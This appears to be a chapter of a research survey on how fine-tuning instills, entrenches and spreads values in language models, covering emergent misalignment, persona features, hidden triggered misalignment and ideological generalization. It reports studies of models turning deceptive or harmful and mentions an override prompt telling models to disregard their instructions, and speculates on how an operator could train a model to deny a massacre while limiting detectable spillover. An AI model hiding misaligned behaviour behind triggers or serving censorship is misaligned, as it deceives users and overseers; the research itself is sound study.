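A model learns nothing from GRPO when it is so confident that it gives the same answer every time. DPO tends to make models confident, which may be why GRPO after DPO amplifies and removes so little. The comparison is not quite even, because in the three-stage sequences the copies went through two rounds of training on their old opinions before the final round, which was meant to change them.

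In these runs, the researchers had instilled the "existing" opinions with a first round of SFT. The base models tended to pick the first option, which hid any opinions they had before that training.

### Same opinions, different histories

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested this with a flip rate, the share of a model's answers for its own side that switch to the other side's answer after an intervention. Three of their interventions leave the parameters unchanged. One adds a sentence to the prompt that attributes the opposing answer to most people or to researchers, another tells the model to disregard its instructions and give that answer, and the third steers its activations. The other two change the parameters by shrinking the update from the last stage of training or by fine-tuning further on the opposing side's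 answers.

The next table compares copies of Llama that all favored Democratic answers after two stages of training but had different leanings after the first stage.

| Leaning after the first stage | Told to disregard instructions | Steered | Last update shrunk | Fine-tuned the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

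The copies that had started neutral were the easiest to talk out of their opinions. Those that had switched parties resisted prompts very well, but 59% of their Democratic answers turned Republican when the researchers weakened the last round of training, so their old opinions were still in the parameters. Merely citing other people's views flipped at most 9% of answers in any group. A test that only asks a model for its views would miss all of this. A model may also comply in training while keeping its earlier values, and its answers would then overstate how much those values had changed.

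A model's training history also affects what it passes on to other models. In the experiment where student models picked up a teacher's leaning from its answers to ordinary exam questions, Liu and colleagues chose teachers whose agreement scores matched to within 0.1 across the training sequences. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO still passed on the most, and those trained with SFT and then DPO passed on the least. Religious opinions transferred more strongly than opinions linked to party or education.

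### What one-sided training takes away

Training a model towards one value can make it less able to answer by an opposing one. This is a problem for a company serving customers with different values, though a censor training a model on the official account probably wouldn't mind. Dierking and colleagues tested for this by describing the opposing value as a principle, such as giving priority to personal choice, and telling the model to answer by it. At the start, the models could follow either value on request. They did so less and less as training towards one value went on, and in the end many chose the trained value's answer whichever value the prompt asked for. SFT, RLHF and DPO all had this effect, and it was stronger when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker.

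The models might have refused to adopt the other view, or they might have lost track of what it was. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers showed them the same questions with a description of one pole and asked only which answer expressed it. The models' ability to identify that answer fell almost in step with how often they followed the instruction. On a minority of questions, a model recognized the right answer and still wouldn't give it.

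The loss was easy to repair. A short round of SFT on the recognition questions alone took final Llama checkpoints from near zero to above 90% on both tests, measured on held-out questions, though the trained pole mostly stayed the default. Some of the recovery may be transfer between two near-identical tasks, since the recognition prompts and the instructions had similar wording. Even so, the speed of the repair suggests that training had made the other view hard to reach without erasing it, much as the party-switching models kept their first opinions.

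### Values from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested whether a model holds values more deeply if it learns them during pretraining. A generator model with a written constitution in its prompt produced short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier had rated harmful. The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a marker that introduces the assistant. They then pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another on the same reflections only in the final stage, and a third on none. All went through the same SFT, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the constitution.

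On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the model trained on reflections throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only late, and about 18 points less often than the model trained without them. For smaller models with a fifth of the pretraining text, those gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. The model trained on reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% barely changed the results on the dilemmas. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples made every model worse, but the model trained on reflections throughout still did best.

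Early values did not help with everything. Late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones, and the chemistry training raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60% in every model the team tried. The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training in the same voice, and most of it was absent when the team used ordinary assistant answers instead. Some of what pretraining taught did carry over without SFT examples. When the team removed every example that cited a given article of the constitution from the SFT data, the early model still cited that article at 21% of the usual rate, while the model without reflections never did.

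*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes that post-training cannot install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. This seems to conflict with the work of Dierking and colleagues, who used a little SFT to move models to either pole of six dimensions. Both findings can hold if post-training mostly brings out values already in the pretraining text, since human writing is full of both collectivists and individualists. It also matters that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used small models, read their choices from the probabilities of the options, and tried only one constitution, a benign one. An operator who controls pretraining could use the same procedure with reflections that praise the general and never mention the killings. It is unknown whether those values would settle as deeply.

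### The pull of the pretraining text

An older theory predicts that an aligned model will drift back towards its pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this property elasticity, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. The theory treats training as a way of compressing data. There is orders of magnitude more pretraining text than alignment data, so pretraining influences the model far more strongly. A pretrained model should therefore resist alignment, and an aligned model should revert quickly towards its pretrained behavior when later training disturbs it. The more alignment had changed the model, the faster it should revert.

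The 2024 experiments tested the first prediction using successive checkpoints of the same model and a dataset for each. Across all the models and datasets tested, training a later checkpoint on the earlier one's data gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's data, so it was easier to move a model back than forward. In the test of the second prediction, models that had trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

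The party experiments show no such rebound. After three-stage training, copies of Llama that had leaned Democratic since the first stage lost 28% of their answers to opposing fine-tuning, compared with 41% for copies that had started neutral. For Republican copies, the figures were 25% and 44%. More training in one direction made an opinion firmer. This doesn't refute the rebound finding, because the fine-tuning pushed models toward the opposing party's answers rather than back to their pretrained state. But it is a reason to doubt that deeply trained values are always the quickest to be lost.

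If elasticity is right, the pull toward pretrained behavior affects good and bad targets alike. It would weaken both a refusal to help with weapons and a denial of the massacre, in proportion to how far each departs from what the pretraining text would lead the model to write. The denial should weaken more, because it contradicts many documents.

### Targets a model already meets

A model's existing behavior can also be so close to a target that training has nothing to add. The clearest numbers come from prompting, which doesn't change the model's parameters. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 400 clinical dilemmas, with and without a medical-ethics constitution in the system prompt. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four principles. Without a constitution, the average for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) was already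 1.89, and no constitution changed it much. Justice started at 1.36 and rose to 1.53 with guidance from the World Health Organization.

The models were beneficent from the start, so neither their final scores nor their gains measure how hard beneficence is to teach. The final scores alone make it look easy to instill, and the gains alone make it look nearly impossible. The same problem affects any comparison between refusing weapons requests, which many models already do, and a target that is new to them.

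The same text also had different effects on different models. The WHO guidance gave eight of the ten models their best overall scores, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25 and reduced its scores on all four principles. Because the text was identical, the difference must come from the models.

### Content or distance?

For opinions and cultural values, the evidence suggests that difficulty depends mostly on the target's distance from the model's starting position. In the removal experiments of Liu and colleagues, the stronger a model's starting opinion, the larger the share of opposing answers needed to remove it. They plotted Republican and Democratic starting points on the same scale. Distance matters a great deal with DPO and GRPO and very little with SFT.

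The same experiments also found a difference between the parties that fits less well with the other results. Among copies of Llama that were neutral after their first stage, those that went on to favor Democratic answers gave up 39% of them when a prompt told them to switch sides, while those that went on to favor Republican answers gave up 10%. After three stages the figures were 54% and 15%. The design treats the two parties alike, so the difference could come from the content of the answers. It could equally come from what Llama absorbed in pretraining, which the researchers had no way to measure.

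Distance also depends on content, which is why a denial of the massacre starts far away. None of these experiments used a target that remote. Millions of people hold each of the opinions tested and have defended them at length in writing, so the models had plenty of material to build on. To isolate the effect of content, an experiment would need to apply the same training to two targets with the same starting probability, one an ordinary opinion and the other a position that almost nobody defends. Until someone runs that experiment, the best-supported answer is that a model's existing values slow training without ruling out either side of an ordinary disagreement, and that an operator who finds those values in the way can use SFT, the method least sensitive to them.

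## Why can training on one narrow subject change a model's whole character?

In the survey experiments, a trained opinion sometimes carried over to related questions and sometimes did not. Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to the training data, in ways the trainer did not intend. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on many other subjects. Training for one target may therefore change much else about a model's behavior, and how much depends partly on the target.

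### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and reported it in 2025. They used SFT to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The users never asked for insecure code, and the replies never warned them about it. The trained model wrote bad code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that didn't involve programming.

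To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The rate therefore depends on which questions are asked.

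A comparison with secure code helps show what causes the effect. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on the insecure code and, separately, on a matching set of secure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score stayed at about 93 after the secure code but fell to 42 after the insecure code. Qwen3-235B's score also fell after the secure code, from 93 to 82, though it fell further, to 61, after the insecure code.

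The other control keeps nearly the same vulnerable code but changes the request, so that the user wants the code for a security course. Betley and colleagues found that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. Apparently the model learns from what a reply implies about its writer, who is a saboteur in the original dataset and a teacher in the control.

That control now looks less reliable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the course version does become misaligned when a question mentions an educational purpose. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions and got 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers from the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% from the course version, the reverse of the expected order. The effect is weak in that model, so the reversal isn't strong evidence.

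Nadaf did find a difference with a finer measurement, which computed the first update each version would make to the model and checked whether it made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely, relative to aligned ones. The insecure version had a stronger effect in that direction on 69% of 75 groups of questions. But the gap was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and a first update on harmless chat had a slightly stronger effect than the results for either the insecure code or its twin would suggest. Much of fine-tuning's effect on unrelated answers seems to have nothing to do with bad intent.

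### A character learned in pretraining

The persona view that Marks and colleagues defend offers an explanation. Pretraining text contains swindlers and saboteurs as well as helpful experts. A saboteur would slip a security hole into someone's program, so training the Assistant to do this strengthens the saboteur character as a whole, including its opinions about dictators.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first had the model write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and training on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad advice about cars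 suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from pretraining text, each with its own activation direction. They compared the activity of every feature on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed the misalignment. The rise in its activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones in every case they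 examined.

Reinforcement learning experiments gave further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in a single field, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is one number per answer, which is too little information to specify a villainous character, so the model probably already had something like one. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The starting model also mattered more than with SFT. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, while the two corresponding versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned after SFT. That makes sense if reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces.

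Wang and colleagues picked their features by looking at models that had already gone wrong, so the toxic persona might only describe the damage. Nadaf tried to address this by finding the character before doing any harmful training. He ran one reply through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the words of the reply are identical, any difference in its activations comes from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions of difference in each. Each set of directions defines a small subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

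If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then removing it from an activation $h$ means replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^{T}h.$$

Nadaf applied this operation at different points and compared each result with a control.

| What Nadaf did with the subspace | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed it from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% untouched, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
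| Removed it from activations only after fine-tuning, while the model answered | Down by 36% | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Removed it from the weight gradients (the updates to the parameters) during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% untouched |
| Added it to the model without any harmful fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector |

The first and last rows are the best evidence so far that the effect works through a structure already in the model. The third row seems to contradict them, but parameter changes that point in other directions can still shift the model's activations along the subspace when it reads a question. The comparison is also inexact because the runs that filtered gradients trained fewer parts of the network.

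The first row has a serious problem, however. Removing the subspace also removed the bad advice that the training was meant to teach, and adherence to it fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have taken away the model's ability to play any reckless character, in which case the result does little to explain why a narrow lesson spreads. Nadaf concedes this, and also that the work covers only one model, which had already gone through post-training, so the subspace may not date from pretraining.

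### Reading about villains and answering like one

If the character comes from pretraining, more text of the same kind should bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this idea in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned, and found features much like those OpenAI had found. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, raised misalignment to 62%.

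They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top pages were full of villains from fan sites, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. The pages that most activated features linked to sarcasm covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone.

Training on those pages mostly failed to produce the effect. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up 1,000 pages per feature and paired each with a question that it could answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers from any run on these human-written texts was 4.6%, and 32% of that run's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini turned the same pages into new question-and-answer pairs, Gemma 3 trained on those pairs gave 10.4% misaligned answers and stayed mostly coherent. Training on pairs written from randomly chosen pages gave 4.0%. So the villainous content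 contributes, but only when it is written as an assistant would write it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the Assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

They couldn't separate the effect of the answer format from that of the phrasing of model-written text, and they note that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human writing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human writing can cause it. The researchers trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted replies to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted replies caused more. This favors the format as the important factor. It fits the persona account less well, because a well-received chemistry answer has nothing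 villainous about it.

### The broad lesson may be easier to learn

Another explanation concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to give bad advice on any subject. The second lesson is simpler because it needs no condition. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes studies in this area, including the one by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, for using varied data and optimization setups, which makes the claim hard to generalize.

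Zhang and colleagues looked directly for a narrow solution, a model that learned risky financial advice equally well but stayed aligned on other topics. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the advice with several learning-rate schedules, but none produced such a model. Where a run with lower training loss was also more aligned, the largest gap in alignment was small and shrank as they sampled more answers. In most cases, the further the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became. This fits the argument of Soligo, Turner and colleagues, although changing the learning rate is a fairly limited way to search for a different solution.

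The optimizer's account and the persona account are compatible. If the model already has a reckless character from pretraining, adopting it is an easy way to lower the loss on reckless answers. But the optimizer's account also implies that the model should learn the narrow solution when the data penalize the broad one, as they would if the bad advice were mixed with harmless examples from other subjects.

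### Damage to the whole cast

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, rather than only swapping one persona for another. They call this persona-model collapse. They had models play 100 personas and, as each one, answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values ten times, using a scale from 0 to 5.

After insecure-code training, the answers clustered at the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before training, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The personas also became less consistent. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, its highest and lowest answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with two cases after secure code. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of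 general knowledge, and GPT-4o still returned the right number every time in a simple lookup task, so it hadn't just stopped following instructions. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 personas also varied along fewer directions after the harmful training.

Much of this instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The four models' scores on Costa and Vicente's index of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. The drop was larger after insecure code in every model. In Qwen3.5 and the smaller Qwen3.6, the datasets that lowered alignment more also pushed the personas' average answers further apart, but each trend is based on four datasets. These results don't show that the loss of consistency causes the misalignment. The same training may cause both, since a model could adopt a darker character and also get worse at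 playing the others.

### Where the harm turns up

The effect is broad but uneven. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on 58 of 83 groups of questions, at rates ranging from zero for some groups to nearly half for others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such unevenness was predictable, using 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary user questions. From the activations each question produced before the harmful training, they could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how safe the answers would be afterwards. Scores after training also correlated with the pretrained model's scores, at about 0.3 on average. So the starting model partly determines where harm will appear. The training data matter too, since different harmful datasets spoil different answers.

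Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to replace the single misalignment rate. They trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and scored each on eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test questions from the subject of the training data. If a behavior's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

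$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room that the training used up. Some of their results, averaged over the thirteen datasets, are below.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
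| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The same data and settings severely damaged one model and left another nearly unchanged, and model size doesn't explain which models changed most. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may be lost ability rather than a change in character. Qwen3.8 mixes two kinds of layer, and the fine-tuning method adjusted only some of the components in most of them, which may fully explain why the model barely changed. The deception figures also look larger than the raw changes, because the models were already deceptive on 46 to 70% of the test items. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of 17 points.

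Domingues and colleagues also scored every fine-tuned model on the eight questions from the original experiment. Each model's rate on these questions tracked the overall amount of damage well, but not the kind of damage. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, so a developer who checked only those questions would have judged those models safe.

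The measurements are also open to criticism. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which rates changed substantially when different judges rescored the same answers, and in their own study they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. In a 2026 paper cited by Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models, and the Qwen3.8 result is consistent with that.

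### Is narrow training a fair stand-in?

All these experiments train a model on only one kind of example, and no company makes a chatbot that way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this objection some force. It measures a model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, before and after fine-tuning, and averages the differences. The average difference reveals what the training was about, even though the passages are unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

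The researchers tried this on 33 narrowly trained models, six of them with emergent misalignment. A GPT-5 agent that could see the traces left by training identified its broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and its specific details over 30 times as well. The researchers suspect overfitting, because when all the examples share one concept, the model can lower its loss by shifting everything it writes towards that concept. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned its target less well. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic proxies for models given broad chat training.

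If so, ordinary data should weaken emergent misalignment too, and at first sight it does. Wang and colleagues saw none on their test questions until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. They could also repair a misaligned model with 35 small training steps on secure code, or nearly so with the same number on good health advice. (The toxic-persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, well before the answers changed.)

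Dubiński and colleagues then showed how much such tests can miss. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions and asked the usual questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and no more than about 2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. The misalignment extended beyond code, since the questions were still about wishes, money and boredom.

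In another of their datasets, only recipes for fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The argument about easy solutions would predict this. The harmless recipes ruled out the simplest lesson, which was to be harmful everywhere, so the model learned to be harmful only when fish were involved, even outside recipes.

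Repairs can also leave misalignment that only certain prompts reveal. After insecure-code training, up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat could make a model look normal on standard tests, while prompts that recalled code still triggered misaligned answers. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' quick repair, because they tested it with ordinary questions. Developers also use inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to each training prompt presenting the bad behavior as allowed, so that the behavior no longer implies a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on standard questions, but that the added sentence and harmless sentences of similar form could then trigger it. Training on the model's own answers, or with written reasoning, reduced the problem without removing it.

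The critics are therefore right that narrow experiments exaggerate how openly a model misbehaves after realistic training. But they haven't shown that realistic training is safe from the effect, which may just become harder to find. Spreading the bad data over more subjects doesn't help either. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of harmful text among four subjects and found 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 15.4% on average when the text covered a single subject, though the increase could be chance.

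### Equal training, unequal spread

SFT's loss covers only the training answers, so two targets can reach the same loss and leave the models behaving differently on other questions, with nothing in the training run to reveal it. Domingues and colleagues paired twelve of their thirteen datasets with a harmless version that used the same prompts and settings but good answers. The harmless versions caused almost no shift in the eight behaviors. Nadaf compared a harmful four-subject mixture with a benign one of the same length. Training on the harmful mixture produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for the benign one.

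These comparisons match the data and the training settings, but not the final loss. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments come closer to matching how well each model learned its target. All but one of their models eventually reached their reward ceiling, whether the reward favored accurate or inaccurate answers, and the models rewarded for inaccuracy grew more misaligned as training went on. The strong form of the critics' claim fails here, but testing the models only on the trained questions would not show it. The gap may even widen with more training, since Zhang and colleagues found that learning harmful advice more thoroughly usually made a model behave worse elsewhere.

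For the two operators, these results lend some support to Marks and colleagues' prediction that training the denial would make a model less honest in general, while training the weapons refusal would not. The same experiments suggest ways a careful censor might limit the spread. The security-course control indicates that an innocent framing helps, at least on questions that don't evoke that framing, and training on Vetter and colleagues' web pages did less harm than training on answers in the Assistant's voice. A model trained on many bland histories that omit the massacre may therefore never learn to associate the omission with lying.

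## What happens when the narrow subject is political?

Training a model on insecure code or poisoned recipes makes it malicious more broadly, which is not very surprising, since almost everyone considers that material bad. An argument for lower taxes, by contrast, is an ordinary opinion that decent people hold. Yet training on opinions about one political topic can also shift a model's views on many others, an effect called ideological generalization. This spread affects how much data it takes to give a model a political outlook, on purpose or by accident, and how closely the result matches what the developer intended.

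### Openly partisan data

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, studied the effect with openly partisan answers. They started from opinion-poll questions and had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then classified each model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the model's score was the average.

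Both models moved towards the trained side on most topics. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Since GPT-4 might just have recognized partisan phrases it had written itself, the team also gave the models the Political Compass, a public questionnaire with its own scoring, and saw the same pattern.

Training on just 100 answers about gender shifted Llama 2's views on the economy and race, and 1,000 partisan answers still had a substantial effect when mixed into about 50,000 ordinary instructions. Immigration was the exception. Llama 2 started out nearly neutral on it, and 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning ones hardly changed it. So a model that scores neutral on a topic may still be easier to shift in one direction than the other.

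One explanation is that a model stores much of its political outlook in one place. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such a place in four small open models. For each topic they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy and compared the copies' activity in every neuron $i$ of the feed-forward layers:

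$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2},$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the neuron's activation at token $j$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answers. They kept roughly the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for each topic. Most of these, about 4.35% of all neurons, were the same for all six topics, and the team called them general political neurons. Copying those neurons' activity from a right-leaning copy into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying the neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic.

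The team then froze the general neurons and repeated the right-leaning training. They report that this reduced the spread by 20% on average, but their figures for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this means a drop of about 0.2 on their scale, or about a third of the spread. Freezing cut the spread from 0.85 to 0.43 after training on crime, but only from 0.55 to 0.51 after training on science. Freezing random neurons didn't reduce the spread, but that control is rather weak, because the general neurons may simply be ones that change a lot in any fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would freeze neurons that change just as much after training without political content. Even if the team's interpretation is right, most of the spread remains when the general neurons are frozen.

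### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether the data need to look partisan. They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital and the left-leaning one stresses the concentration of wealth. The answers are factually defensible and pass automated moderation. The researchers then used SFT to train a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

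They measured the result in two ways. Breadth is the range of subjects on which a model's outlook changes. An AI judge scores each answer's political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on question $p$ in subject $k$ is

$$D_k(p) = L_k^{\text{tuned}}(p) - L_k^{\text{before}}(p),$$

where $L_k^{\text{tuned}}(p)$ is the fine-tuned model's average score when it answers the question several times, and $L_k^{\text{before}}(p)$ is the average for GPT-4.1 before this training. A subject counts towards breadth if $\bar D_k$, the average shift across its questions, differs significantly from zero. Amplification is the part of the shift that prompting can't reproduce:

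$$\bar D_k^{\text{tuned}} - \bar D_k^{\text{prompted}}.$$

The second term is the average shift of the untrained GPT-4.1 when its system prompt contains five of the training examples and an instruction to carry their style, perspective and values over to all topics.

The right-leaning and left-leaning models both shifted significantly on all ten political and cultural subjects tested, which ranged from criminal justice to cultural taste. They also shifted on everyday matters such as vacation planning, but barely at all on neutral questions about hobbies like jigsaw puzzles. In literal choices between left and right, such as at a fork in the road, the left-leaning model chose right 36% of the time and the right-leaning model 49%, compared with 45% before training.

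Graham and colleagues wrote 85 questions to probe for hard-right positions, such as race science, and 85 to probe for hard-left ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these questions push for an extreme reply, so the team also asked eight open ones, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", and counted how often the answers were extreme. The average shifts below combine their figures for the ten subjects.

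| Training data | Average shift | Hard-right set | Hard-left set | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.19 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant's tone | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
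| Left-leaning economics, assistant's tone | +0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Right-coded music | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-coded music | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Workplace advice | +0.15 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |

The economics data contains nothing about race, but the right-leaning model, when asked about Black people, attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. The left-leaning model, asked to make the best case for violent revolution, argued that real redistribution usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Neither model lost general ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, was 94.6% before training and stayed within one point afterward.

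The balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on all ten subjects, probably because it starts out left of center, so training it toward the middle moves it right. The balanced model also scored 0.28 on the hard-right set at first, the same as the right-leaning model. But when Graham and colleagues reran that set with five answers per question instead of three, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29 and the original 0.14. So the balanced data did make the model somewhat more extreme under pressure, but less so than the partisan data.

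Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly style, without changing their content, reduced the average shift to the right by about a third and almost eliminated extreme answers to open questions. Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful web text had wider effects after a model rewrote it as question-and-answer pairs. The economics data were already in that form, and the rewriting changed only the voice. A chatbot's voice may make the model less likely to adopt a new character.

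### Guessing a person from their taste

The music data contained no policy. In 100 answers about songs and artists, one speaker prefers country music and the other prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. Training on the country fan's answers produced the most extreme of all the political models. Those answers also carry more social signals than a list of songs would. In one, the speaker recommends Johnny Cash to parents because the lyrics "aren't filthy."

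Two more datasets of 150 answers contrasted a snobbish lover of classical music with a speaker open to every genre. The model trained on the snob's answers moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, and its average shift was close to zero. Its views, like a conservatory professor's, didn't fit neatly into either party.

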